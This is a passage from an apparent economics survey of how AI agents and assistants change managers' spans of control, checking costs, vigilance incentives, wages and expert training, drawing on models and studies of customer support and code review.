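The closest evidence Farach cites is a benchmark by Pan and colleagues that tests how well AI models choose between directions in software and research projects. The models were right 62% of the time when the evidence that settled the choice was already available, but only 21% when it emerged after substantial further work. This fits the idea that some decisions are hard to hand over to AI.

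But advice from earlier attempts at the same 41 tasks raised the success rate from 15% to 34%, so the floor may fall as companies record what worked. Also, the benchmark measures how often a model chooses well, whereas f is the time a manager spends per worker. A manager might still spend that time, even if the AI chooses better, because the firm wants someone to be accountable.

Farach suggests testing this directly by checking whether managers still spend the same time per subordinate on these decisions after AI has taken over routine coordination. Researchers would need to decide which decisions count before looking at spans. Otherwise they could call whatever managers still do a floor and use it to explain any limit on the span.

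### Fewer layers and wider average spans

If spans can widen far enough, a firm can remove a layer of management. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, Banerjee and Singh (2026) use a model to find the number of layers that minimises cost, including an allowance for risk, and then work out what that number implies for the average span.

In Banerjee and Singh's model, managers cost more the higher they are, and more at every level in firms with more layers. If the model's cost parameter is 0.1, the head of a firm with three levels of managers costs 2.2 times as much as a front-line worker, compared with 1.4 times in a firm with two. Banerjee and Singh assume that the cost of AI managers rises no faster than that of human managers, which makes AI most attractive near the top, unless the risk of using it there is too high. They conclude that a firm with access to AI will have the same number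 of layers as before or fewer.

The wider span then follows from arithmetic. A firm with 1,000 workers that goes from three levels of managers to two must raise its average span from ten to about 32 to keep the same capacity to do the work. Unlike in Xu and colleagues' model, the span does not narrow first, because workers here do not bring problems to experts and the firm does not change what its workers know when help becomes cheaper.

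The weak point is an assumption that Banerjee and Singh call layer redundancy. If a firm has more layers than it would need without AI, they assume it can remove at least one without raising its costs whenever AI makes higher-level coordination cheaper. This comes close to assuming the result. It also leaves open whether the remaining managers have enough time, since the model doesn't limit how many people one manager can supervise.

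If Farach's floor is 4%, meaning that each worker needs at least 4% of a manager's time, no span can exceed 25, and two levels of managers can support at most 625 workers. The firm with 1,000 workers would still need a third level, however cheap AI became. If the floor were 2%, two levels could support up to 2,500 workers, and the firm could remove the third.

The average span in Banerjee and Singh's model also counts positions, which people or AI agents can fill. If AI agents fill 22 of the 32 positions under a manager, the span in the model has more than tripled, but the manager still supervises ten people.

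## How much expert time AI saves on questions and costs in checking

How much an expert's span changes in these models depends on how often workers refer problems, how long it takes to check an AI output, how often the output is wrong, and how long a correction takes. Most values in the examples so far were illustrative. Researchers have measured parts of all four, mainly in customer support and software, but rarely in the form the models use.

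### Requests for a manager in customer support

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied a support desk much like the one in the examples. They followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large US company that sells business software. An assistant built on GPT-3 suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly between the autumn of 2020 and early 2021, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with colleagues who did not yet have it.

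Before agents had the AI assistant, customers asked for a manager in about 6% of chats. With the assistant, these requests fell by almost a quarter, to about 4.5%. The fall seems to have been larger among less skilled and less experienced agents, though those estimates are noisy. A larger fall would make sense if the AI gave these agents knowledge they lacked.

Agents made a quarter fewer requests per chat but handled about 15% more chats per hour, so requests per 100 agents fell from about 14.4 an hour to 12.5. If each request took the same amount of a manager's time, each manager could support only about 15% more agents. The increase would have been a third if agents had not handled more chats per hour.

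Even this counts a customer's request for a manager as a referral, though the request may not have led to one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on how many chats went to a manager. Customers usually ask for one when they feel the agent isn't dealing with their problem. The share of chats that agents resolved rose by only 1.3 percentage points, from 82%, which was not statistically significant. Customers' messages, however, became much friendlier. The assistant may have prevented requests more by making agents sound competent than by helping them solve more problems.

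The AI assistant may have saved managers more time on training. Managers at the company held a weekly feedback session with each agent. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who did not. When the software failed, agents who had used it still worked faster than they had before AI, so they had apparently learned from it. Xu and colleagues' model leaves out such learning and covers only changes in hiring, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not observe.

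GPT-3 is now very old. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, with an assistant that drafts a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat. Agents finished chats faster and customers gave higher ratings, but customers were just as likely to come back with the same problem within three days. Quality fell among the agents with the best previous ratings. By the basic rule, faster chats would reduce the number of agents each expert can supervise if agents still referred the same share of problems.

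### How often an AI agent needs a person

Alibaba has also tested an AI agent that conducts the chat itself. In August 2024, the company randomly chose 302 of 647 service workers to supervise it (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). The AI handled only standardised issues, which made up about 6% of chats, and the workers dealt with the rest themselves. An algorithm flagged AI chats that were going wrong and passed them to the worker, who could also step in without a flag.

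Workers took over in 65% of the 11,069 chats that the AI started. The table compares the AI's chats with similar ones that workers handled from beginning to end.

| What happened in the chat | Share of AI chats | Length of chat | Customer rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The algorithm flagged a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No significant change |
| The algorithm flagged a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | 0.93 lower |
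| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | 0.52 lower |
| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | 0.86 lower |

Correction time depends partly on when the worker steps in. In Alibaba's customer service chats, the algorithm tended to flag frustrated customers late, when workers could do little to improve the chat. Workers then replied more slowly and wrote less than in other chats they took over, and more of these customers had to contact the company again.

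If workers were busy for the whole of every chat they took over and spent no time on the others, the AI would have saved about 22% of worker time on the chats it started. The real saving could have been larger, because the AI handled the first part of each chat, or smaller, because workers also had to monitor the chats they didn't take over. A system built on a 2026 model would presumably need help less often.

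### Who reviews the code

Software teams keep unusually good records of checking. A developer usually submits a change as a *pull request*, which another developer reviews before the change goes into the shared code. The pull request's history shows who reviewed the change and when.

An early study, *Generative AI and the Nature of Work* (Hoffmann, Boysel and colleagues, 2024), compared developers with and without free access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code. GitHub gave this access to people who worked on highly ranked open-source projects. MIT Sloan reports that the study followed 187,000 developers from a year before Copilot's launch until two years after. Those with access did 24.9% less project management and shifted their effort towards coding. They also worked more on their own, and less able developers changed the most. The effects were strongest in the first year, according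 to *Inside the research*, GitHub's interview with two of the researchers.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that AI could flatten hierarchies. That would follow if the coordination work had disappeared, but it may have moved to someone else. Xu, Medappa and colleagues (not the Xu and colleagues who built the model) looked for such a shift in open-source projects owned by Microsoft in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025). They compared projects in the programming languages that Copilot supported at its first release, in June 2021, with projects in other languages.

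The least active contributors submitted 17.7% more pull requests after the release, and pull requests needed 2.4% more rework before they met the projects' standards. Core developers, the most experienced contributors, reviewed 6.5% more and saved 19% fewer code changes of their own.

The extra reviews alone probably don't explain a 19% fall in the code core developers wrote. If a core developer had spent 20 hours a week on reviews and 20 on writing code, 6.5% more reviews would take 1.3 hours, while writing 19% less code would free 3.8. Each review would have to take about 12% longer to account for the remaining 2.5 hours. That is possible, but some core developers may have done less work.

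These findings may be compatible with those of Hoffmann and colleagues, who measured what developers do when they get the assistant themselves. In the Microsoft projects, the people whose code the core developers had to review also had the assistant.

#### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses more recent data, covering 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. The company reached this target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's labels.

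| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests (earlier level = 1) | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers who review (earlier level = 1) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with written comments from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while the number they approved without comment doubled.

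To keep its old standard of human comments on 39% of all pull requests, the company would have needed about 2.8 times as many reviewers as before, instead of 1.5 times. This estimate uses the actual increase in pull requests with human comments, which was about 1.7-fold overall, or roughly 11% per reviewer. The number of active developers also grew by about half, so the number of developers per reviewer hardly changed. Under the old standard, it would have nearly halved. The reviewers are developers who check each other's work, not a separate layer of experts, so this ratio isn't quite a span of control.

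Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Much of the old reviewing may have been unnecessary, or the damage may take longer to appear than the period the data cover. Counting reversals also leaves out defects that nobody has noticed.

#### Review time and waiting time

Among changes of similar size by the same author, He and colleagues found that those written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging. That figure covers only changes that a person reviewed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), however, reports that in public GitHub projects, pull requests written by AI agents merged faster than human ones in every month of the data. But people reviewed fewer of the AI agents' pull requests, and a change that nobody reviews can merge at once.

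Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites a far larger figure from Faros AI, a vendor that tracked 22,000 developers. Faros AI found that the median review duration rose by 441.5% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Other changes in those teams may have contributed, and the vendor has a commercial interest in the subject.

Both figures measure elapsed time, which includes waiting, whereas t_v counts only the minutes of work. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from submission to finished review is the working time divided by the share of the day that the reviewer is free. If a review takes 20 minutes of work and the reviewer is busy half the time, the author waits 40 minutes on average. If the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, the author waits 200 minutes. Long review times therefore show that reviewers are short of time, but not that AI's code is harder to check. OpenAI's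 GDPval, which timed the reviewing itself, comes closer to measuring t_v.

AI can also review code, but it is unclear how much work this saves people. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational, and those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up. The teams with the most to review may have been the first to try it, which would hide a benefit. In another survey, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of reviewers called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a problem, but only 25.9% considered it a major one.

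### Why checking does not shrink in step with errors

Fewer errors mean fewer corrections, but someone still has to read every output, and how well they read it may change too.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 radiology experiment in which readers rated scans after seeing an AI's suggestion. Inexperienced readers chose the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. If readers like these checked the ratings of an AI with a 10% error rate, about 26% of the final ratings would be wrong, compared with 10% without the check, because the readers would miss most of the AI's errors and overrule many of its correct ratings. This supports Xu and colleagues' assumption that a check is worth having only if the checker knows the subject.

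More accurate AI can also make people less careful. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with the help of AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its advice blindly, while those whose AI was right only 75% of the time stayed more alert. A firm that recorded only the minutes spent on checking would see t_v fall as its AI improved, and might conclude that each expert could support more workers, even though the experts were checking less carefully.

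#### What it costs to keep people vigilant

Bastani and Cachon (2025) argue that careless checking is a rational response to how firms pay checkers. A firm cannot easily see how carefully someone checked, so it pays for correct results. When the AI is nearly always right, a checker who approves everything gets nearly all the reward.

Suppose a company pays a specialist a fixed sum for each correct answer, and a careful check catches every error but takes effort the specialist values at $2. Checking raises the chance of a correct answer by the AI's error rate, so at an error rate of 10%, the company has to pay at least $20 per correct answer to make checking worthwhile for the specialist. At 1%, it has to pay at least $200. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, explains that a firm may then delay using better AI, accept occasional failures, or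 even choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general version. With a fixed reward per correct answer, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's error rate. More elaborate rules, such as a bonus for a perfect month, might slow this growth but cannot stop it. For checkers who don't mind risk, the minimum pay still grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it doubles when the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. Random spot checks don't help either, because a specialist who approves everything will pass nearly all of them.

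The proof assumes that pay cannot be negative. If the company could fine specialists $200 for each error they missed, careful specialists would never pay the fine, and vigilance would cost the company little. Few employers can impose such fines, although the threat of dismissal works in a similar way. The proof also leaves out professional pride. The argument explains why vigilance may get expensive, but nobody has shown that a real firm's costs rise as 1/p.

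Yin and colleagues' remedy is to plant errors. If 5% of the answers that specialists see contain a deliberate mistake, and the company pays $40 for each one they correct, a careful check earns an average of $2 no matter how accurate the AI is. At the support desk with 24-minute referrals, where each check takes nine minutes, the planted answers would add about 4% to the time specialists spend on AI answers if they only had to spot the mistakes. Specialists must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes.

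#### Keeping the skill to check

People may also forget how to do work that they only check. In the model in *The Institutional Window*, experts learn from working through cases where the AI fails and lose skill on cases they leave to it. To stay as good as they are, they must work through at least this share of cases themselves:

share = F / (L·p + F),

where p is the AI's failure rate, L is how much they learn from each failure, and F is how much they forget with each case they leave to the machine. If L and F are equal, the share is 83% when the AI fails in 20% of cases and 95% when it fails in 5%. Better AI gives experts fewer failures to learn from, so they need more practice.

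Taken literally, this would cancel most of the time that AI saves. The shares are so high because, in this version, experts learn nothing from cases the AI gets right. If reading a correct answer taught them something, the shares would be lower. They would still rise as the AI improved, unless experts learned as much from a correct answer as from working through a failure. A firm could also keep its experts in practice with exercises instead of live cases.

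### Checking everything or checking a sample

A firm can save expert time by checking only some outputs, and how much it loses depends on how it picks them. The next table uses the desk with 24-minute referrals, where a check takes nine minutes, a correction takes another 24, and one AI answer in ten is wrong. In the third row, the firm flags suspicious answers, for example by using the AI's stated confidence, and the flagged 30% contain 80% of the errors.

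| What specialists check | Specialist time per AI answer | Wrong answers that reach customers |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 11.4 minutes | 0% |
| A random 30% | 3.4 minutes | 7% |
| The 30% most suspicious | 4.6 minutes | 2% |
| Nothing | 0 minutes | 10% |

Random checks are a poor way to catch errors. Each check takes as much time and is as likely to find an error as any other, so if one is worthwhile, checking every answer is too. Random checks are useful for measuring the error rate. A random sample of 400 answers would measure a 10% rate to within about three percentage points. Checking only the answers flagged as suspicious removes most of the errors in less than half the time of a full check, but only if the flags are reliable.

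How well flags pick out mistakes can matter more than small differences in accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but only 29.6% of the second's. With random review, both systems would have needed almost the same amount, so the second system's mistakes were probably easier to identify in advance. A reviewer could cover about a third more work from the second system.

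#### Models that know as much but guess more

A model's reliability also depends on what it does when it doesn't know the answer. Some tests of factual knowledge report a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly where it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. This is different from the share of all its answers that are wrong.

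Suppose two models each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first guesses wrong on 240 of the other 400, a hallucination rate of 60%. The second guesses wrong on only 40, a rate of 10%. Although both get the same number right, 29% of the first model's answers are wrong (240 of 840), compared with 6% of the second's (40 of 640). In the formulas, h is this share of answers that are wrong. Xu and colleagues don't tie h to capability, and they cite evidence that more advanced models can make at least as many errors as weaker ones.

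If specialists check every answer, the second model saves them little time. They still spend 24 minutes on each of the 400 questions that a model can't answer, whether they are correcting a wrong guess or handling a referral. They save only the nine minutes of checking per guess, and because the second model makes 200 fewer guesses, the average falls from 17.2 minutes per question to 15.4. If nobody checks, the first model sends customers six times as many wrong answers as the second. A low hallucination rate is therefore most useful to a firm that wants to stop checking every answer.

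### One person and several AI agents

Someone who runs several AI agents at once has a kind of span too, with software in place of workers. Robotics researchers studied the same problem for people who operate several robots. They call the number of robots one person can handle *fan-out* and estimate it as

fan-out = (time a machine can run unattended / time each intervention takes) + 1.

Suppose a coding agent works for 50 minutes and then needs ten minutes of a developer's time to check the result and set the next task. While it runs, the developer can attend to five others, so the fan-out is 50/10 + 1 = 6. This is the basic rule for the span in another form, since each agent takes ten minutes in every 60, or a sixth of the developer's time. It also has the same weakness, because several agents can get stuck at once.

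Agents that can work longer without help should increase the fan-out, but longer runs also produce more output to check. Suppose the expert spends four of the ten minutes remembering what the agent was doing, which takes the same time however long the run, and the other six reading 50 minutes' worth of output.

| Length of unattended run | Time per intervention | Fan-out | Fan-out if every intervention took ten minutes |
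|---|---|---|---|
| 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 6.0 | 6 |
| 100 minutes | 16 minutes | 7.3 | 11 |
| 400 minutes | 52 minutes | 8.7 | 41 |
| 800 minutes | 100 minutes | 9.0 | 81 |

If people read everything, the fan-out in this example is limited to about 9.3. The developer can raise that limit only by reading faster or reading less.

The number of agents is also a poor measure of how much work gets done. If a faster model finished the 50-minute job in ten minutes, the fan-out would fall from six to two, but the developer would still check six jobs an hour, so output would be the same.

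Most agents don't run unattended for long. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of 86 systems in use across 26 fields. Of these systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to judge the results.

The Alibaba workers had about three chats open at a time, but the AI ran so few of them that workers rarely supervised more than one AI chat at once. They could follow the AI's chats on a screen and relied on the algorithm to alert them. If Alibaba had given some workers only AI chats, with 65% of chats needing a person and those chats taking about a fifth longer than usual, each worker could have handled only about 1.3 times as many chats as without AI. If only 10% needed a person, each worker could have handled about eight times as many. That would fall to about six times as many if watching each chat took 5% of the time needed to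 handle one.

In early 2025, the average active developer at the company studied by He and colleagues submitted 21 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44, and AI wrote most of those. The records show how colleagues reviewed the pull requests, but not how many agents a developer ran at once or how carefully developers read the code before submitting it. Much of the checking may now happen during that reading.

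Nobody seems to know how many agents a person can supervise well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call it crucial to find out how many an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors, but they give no number. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that supervising agents can wear down the attention it requires, because the work is tedious and there is so much output to review. The number also depends on what the agents do. Tomašev and colleagues argue for tighter control over actions that people can't undo, such as deleting a database or making a trade. If each agent works for ten minutes and then needs an approval that takes two minutes, one person can supervise at most six, even if the agents never make a mistake.

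## How pay and the supply of experts change the result

In the calculations for the support desk, the company could hire any number of agents and specialists, at any level of knowledge, without affecting their pay. That assumption is reasonable for one company. But if every company buys the same AI and looks for the same kind of agent, those agents' pay will rise. The best agents may also become specialists, or some specialists may go back to answering tickets. In the long run, the supply of good specialists depends on whom today's agents learn from, and automation can affect that too.

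### An economy in which people choose their jobs

Ide and Talamàs let pay and occupations adjust. Their model, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2025, applies a knowledge hierarchy to a whole economy. People differ in how much they know, and their knowledge is fixed. Each person can be a worker, be an expert or work alone. Firms have at most two layers and compete for staff until none makes a profit. Each solved problem is worth 1. Experts can fail too, so if an expert knows 90% of the problem range, the team solves 90% of its problems.

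Under the basic rule, experts can support more workers when those workers know more. With t_c at 0.5, an expert can support two workers who know nothing, five who solve 60% of problems alone, or 13 who solve 85%. This span determines how steeply an expert's pay rises with the expert's own knowledge. If an expert with five workers learned to solve another 1% of problems, the team would produce about 0.05 more, and competition between firms would raise the expert's pay by the same amount.

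The model represents AI as *AI agents*, which all have the same knowledge, z, and each use one unit of computing power. *Autonomous* AI can do anything a person with knowledge z can do, including working under an expert or acting as one. *Non-autonomous* AI can only give advice. Ide and Talamàs assume there is more computing power than people can use, so some autonomous agents have to work alone. An agent working alone produces z on average, so firms pay z to rent one.

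The effects of autonomous AI depend on whether it knows as much as someone who was a worker before it arrived or someone who was an expert. Ide and Talamàs call the first kind of AI *basic* and the second *advanced*. The same AI could therefore be basic in a rich country, where becoming an expert takes a lot of knowledge, and advanced in a poorer one.

### Replacing one expert's workers

In their illustrations, Ide and Talamàs assume that people's knowledge is spread evenly between 0 and 1, set t_c at 0.5, and compare AI that can solve 42.5% of problems with AI that can solve 85%. The table applies their formulas to an expert who can solve about 97% of problems and supervised five human workers before AI.

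| Workers | Problems each solves alone | Cost of each | Span | Team's output | Expert's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 0.69 | 5.0 | 4.87 | 1.41 |
| Basic AI agents | 42.5% | 0.425 | 3.5 | 3.39 | 1.91 |
| Advanced AI agents | 85% | 0.85 | 13.3 | 12.99 | 1.65 |

With basic AI, the expert's span narrows by 30%, but their pay rises by 35% because the agents are much cheaper than the people were, even though they need help more often. With advanced AI, the span is nearly three times as wide as before, yet the expert earns less than with basic AI. An advanced agent costs 0.85 to rent and produces 0.97 with the expert's help, which leaves only 0.12 per agent for the expert.

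### Spans and pay across the economy

The next table gives the results for everyone, using the same values. It includes AI that can only advise, which I discuss below. The spans are for human experts.

| | No AI | Autonomous, basic | Autonomous, advanced | Advice only, z = 0.425 | Advice only, z = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who are experts | 24% | 47% | 15% | 19% | 2% |
| Average span, counting AI agents | 3.2 | 3.1 | 7.7 | 3.7 | 14 |
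| Average span, counting only people | 3.2 | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 14 |
| Widest span | 8.5 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 10.4 | 112 |
| Pay of the least knowledgeable person | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| Pay of the most knowledgeable person | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.56 | 1.24 |

Basic AI makes routine work cheap, which raises the demand for experts. In this example, the more knowledgeable workers become experts, doubling the share of people who are experts, and another 11% of people work alone. Everyone who was already an expert switches to supervising AI agents, each with a span of 3.5. That is wider than before for about 70% of them and narrower for the rest, who used to supervise the best workers. The remaining human workers have to rely on the new experts, who know less than the old ones.

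The average span hardly changes if we count AI agents, but it falls from 3.2 to 0.9 if we count only people. A survey like Gallup's would show a sharp drop in spans even though the experts are just as busy as before.

Advanced AI moves people in the other direction. It competes with the weakest experts, some of whom become workers, and everyone who remains an expert has a wider span than before. In a December 2024 version of the paper, Ide and Talamàs also find that basic AI eliminates the largest firms, measured by output, while advanced AI makes the largest firms even larger. If the AI is advanced enough, each of these firms consists of one human expert and a team of AI agents.

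Total pay rises with either kind of autonomous AI, but people who know about as much as the AI always lose. With advanced AI, people gain if they can solve less than 63% of problems or more than 95%. With basic AI, only the more knowledgeable gain. The December 2024 version puts the cutoff for gaining at 48%, but the model's own wage formulas put it at about 61%. Under those formulas, a person who can solve 48% of problems would work alone and earn 0.48, down from 0.61 before AI.

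Everyone keeps a job in these examples because Ide and Talamàs assume that there is always more work than people and AI agents can do. In an earlier version of the paper, they also consider what happens when computing power is so plentiful that the work runs out. Everyone who knows less than the AI is then unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people work on the problems that the AI can't solve.

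### AI that can only advise

Non-autonomous AI can't work by itself, so its advice is free when there is more computing power than workers can use. The least knowledgeable workers gain the most, because they can ask the AI for help and keep everything they produce. With advice from an AI that knows 85% of the range, even a person who knows nothing earns 0.85.

This kind of AI lets each remaining expert supervise more workers. The workers who need the most help now ask the AI instead, and some of the weaker experts become workers, so the remaining experts get more knowledgeable teams. But the experts' pay can still fall, as it does in both examples, because the AI competes with them as an adviser and makes their workers more expensive.

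The very wide spans in the last column depend on the assumption that a worker can ask for help only once. A worker who knows 80% of the range would gain little from an AI that knows 85%, so they ask a human expert instead. If workers could try the AI first and then an expert, everyone who knows less than the AI would do so, and each would bring the expert no more questions than a worker who knows 85% of the range.

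Total output is higher when AI is autonomous. A government that allowed AI only to advise would therefore reduce inequality but also lower output. Ide and Talamàs do not estimate how much output would fall.

### What happens if someone has to check the agents

An AI agent in this model either solves a problem or takes it to the expert, as a person with the same knowledge would. It never produces a wrong answer that looks right, so nobody spends time checking its answers. Xu and colleagues assume instead that a person checks every output.

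Suppose the expert in Ide and Talamàs's model also has to check every problem that an agent believes it has solved. Each agent then takes up (1 − z)t_c + z·t_v of the expert's time. If each check takes nine minutes (t_v = 0.3), an expert who supervised five human workers could supervise three advanced agents, down from 13 without checks. To supervise more than five, the expert would have to finish each check in less than about 4.4 minutes. With basic AI, nine-minute checks would reduce the number of agents from 3.5 to 2.4, a smaller change because basic agents solve fewer problems that need checking.

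The model also puts all knowledge on one scale, so whoever knows more can solve every problem that others can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption and lets AI know more than people in one respect and less in another. A person and an AI can then solve some problems together that neither could solve alone. Changes in spans also become harder to predict, because the AI no longer clearly belongs above or below a given person in the hierarchy.

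### How new experts learn

Ide and Talamàs take everyone's knowledge as given, but experts have to learn what they know, and much of it is hard to write down. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who do routine work for an expert and become experts in the next generation, with the same skill as the person they worked for.

In the revised version of the model, from 2026, each expert needs a fixed set of routine tasks done. Novices do the tasks that machines can't, so automation reduces the number of novices per expert, n. There are as many novices as experts in each generation. If every team has n novices, only the best 1/n of experts are needed to run the teams, and they teach all the novices. Skill, and with it output, grows from one generation to the next by a factor that approaches

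n^θ,

where θ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest. If n is 1 or less, growth eventually stops.

In Ide's example, automation cuts the number of novices per expert, n, from 1.7 to 1.2, with θ at 0.5 and machines twice as productive as novices. Output immediately rises by 68%. But the best experts now take fewer novices, so the remaining novices have to learn from weaker experts. The share of experts needed to teach all the novices rises from the top 59% to the top 83%. Growth per generation falls from 30% to about 10%, and after three generations output is slightly lower than it would have been without the automation.

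No novice loses a job in this example, but fewer novices learn from the best people. Counting entry-level jobs would miss this problem.

The best experts automate anyway because nobody pays them enough to teach. Novices would pay to work for a top expert, but they have no savings and can't borrow against future earnings. They can only offer to work for less, and their pay can't go below zero. Automation can therefore make society worse off if people give enough weight to the future.

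#### How large the loss might be

The 2025 version includes a rough calculation for the United States. It assumes that output per person grows by 2% a year, that 65% of this growth comes from experts passing on their skills, and that people spend 20 years as novices and 20 as experts.

| Entry-level tasks automated | Change in annual growth | Output after 10 years | Output after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
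| 5% | −0.05 percentage points | 0.7% to 1.2% higher | 3.3% to 3.8% lower |
| 30% | −0.35 percentage points | 7% to 12% higher | 16% to 20% lower |

Ide says this is an illustration, not a formal calibration. It leaves out any new junior jobs that AI might create and any boost it might give to innovation. The result is also very sensitive to the 65% share of growth attributed to passing on skills. If that share were half as large, automating 30% of entry-level tasks would reduce annual growth by about 0.08 percentage points instead of 0.35.

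Some evidence supports the mechanism, but it doesn't show how large the effect is. Ide cites a study of a large company in which younger engineers got more feedback when they sat with experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. Other studies he cites find that people who start their careers in a bad year, or at a smaller employer, can still be behind many years later. None of these studies is about automation, and Ide notes little systematic evidence on whether technology moves junior staff to weaker mentors.

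### When fewer novices per expert does no harm

A narrower span doesn't slow learning if the lost jobs taught people nothing. Suppose a specialist has ten trainees, four of whom only copy data between systems and never see how the specialist works. If a machine takes over the copying, the span falls from ten to six, but the specialist still passes on their skill to the other six. Automation begins to harm learning only when it reaches their jobs. Ide concludes that early automation may leave growth unchanged or raise it, while later automation slows it.

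Smaller groups may also learn better. In another extension, only a share of an expert's novices acquire the expert's skill, and this share can depend on the size of the group. Growth then depends on the number who learn. If 30% of novices learn the job in a group of ten and 60% do in a group of six, the smaller group produces 3.6 new experts on average and the larger one produces three. If novices learn a lot from each other, however, a smaller group can produce fewer experts, because it has fewer novices and each is less likely to learn.

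Automation can even increase the number of novices per expert if it saves the expert enough time. In the basic model each expert runs one project, but Ide also considers experts who can run several. If automation halves the number of novices on each project, the expert has to run more than twice as many projects to supervise more novices overall. This requires machines that are much more productive than novices, and projects where automating some tasks makes the rest quicker to supervise. If the supervision times for all the tasks just add up, the expert can't supervise more novices, because each novice takes as much time as before and the machines take some as well.

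AI could also make up for a narrower span by helping experts come up with new ideas, or by creating new tasks for novices. In the 2025 version, AI advisers give novices some of the expertise they would otherwise miss, but that access also makes them less willing to accept low pay in return for training.

### Which single-firm results hold up

The basic rule for the span still holds, since it only adds up an expert's time, but firms' ability to adjust their workers' knowledge changes. A single company can replace its agents with people who know more or less, but all companies together are limited to the existing workforce, at least until more people are trained.

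This makes the span narrow more in the early stages of worker-level automation. At the desk with 15-minute referrals, if an AI answers 40% of tickets, the company looks for agents who can solve 49% of tickets alone instead of 41%, and the span falls only from 3.37 to 3.25. If every company wants such agents and their number doesn't grow, the premium on knowledge, k, rises until companies settle for the agents they already have. With w unchanged, k would rise from 0.8 to about 1.5, and the span would fall to 2.8.

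Ide and Talamàs's results for basic AI are similar. The best workers become experts, so the average human worker knows 21% of the problem range, down from 38%. Experts who still supervise people have an average of 2.5 workers each, compared with 3.2 before AI.

When AI helps workers with hard problems, the span may not narrow at all. It narrowed at the desk with 24-minute referrals because the company switched to agents who know less. If all companies try to switch, those agents become more expensive relative to better ones. With w again unchanged, k would have to fall from 0.8 to about 0.45 for companies to keep their current agents, and the span would then widen from 3.57 to 4.6 when AI helps with 44% of hard tickets. This agrees with the finding that advice-only AI widens the span of everyone who remains an expert.

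I am most doubtful about the sudden drop in agents per specialist under expert-level automation, where the company needed 72% more specialists per agent as soon as it adopted the AI. At that point, the company was only just breaking even on the AI. If many companies tried to hire that many extra specialists at once, specialists' pay would rise. Adopting the AI would then not be worthwhile until it became more capable, and by then the drop would be smaller.

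The effect of the late widening under worker-level automation is harder to judge because it depends on what the workers learn. When the machine does 90% of the tasks, each specialist has 12 agents, which in Ide's model would spread the best specialists' skills quickly. But those agents spend about five-sixths of their time checking and redoing the machine's work. If that teaches them little of what the specialist knows, the company could struggle to find its next specialist despite its very wide span.

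## What has happened to spans in firms that use AI

In the models, the same AI can narrow one firm's span and widen another's, so we cannot tell from theory alone what is happening in practice. A direct test would count the workers each expert supports before and after a firm adopts AI. Studies of whole firms have instead measured related things, such as the number of layers, the mix of junior and senior staff, or the size of managers' teams. Any of these can change while the span stays the same.

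### Layers inferred from people's careers

Listed companies rarely publish their organisation charts, so *Corporate Hierarchy* (Ewens and Giroud, 2025) uses the online résumés of about seven million employees to estimate the layers of 3,128 listed US companies from 2016 to 2023. The method treats career moves as evidence of rank. If support agents at a company often become team leaders and team leaders rarely become agents, team leaders probably rank higher. If people move between two jobs in both directions, the ranking is uncertain and the method tends to put both jobs in the same layer. The average company has nine or ten layers.

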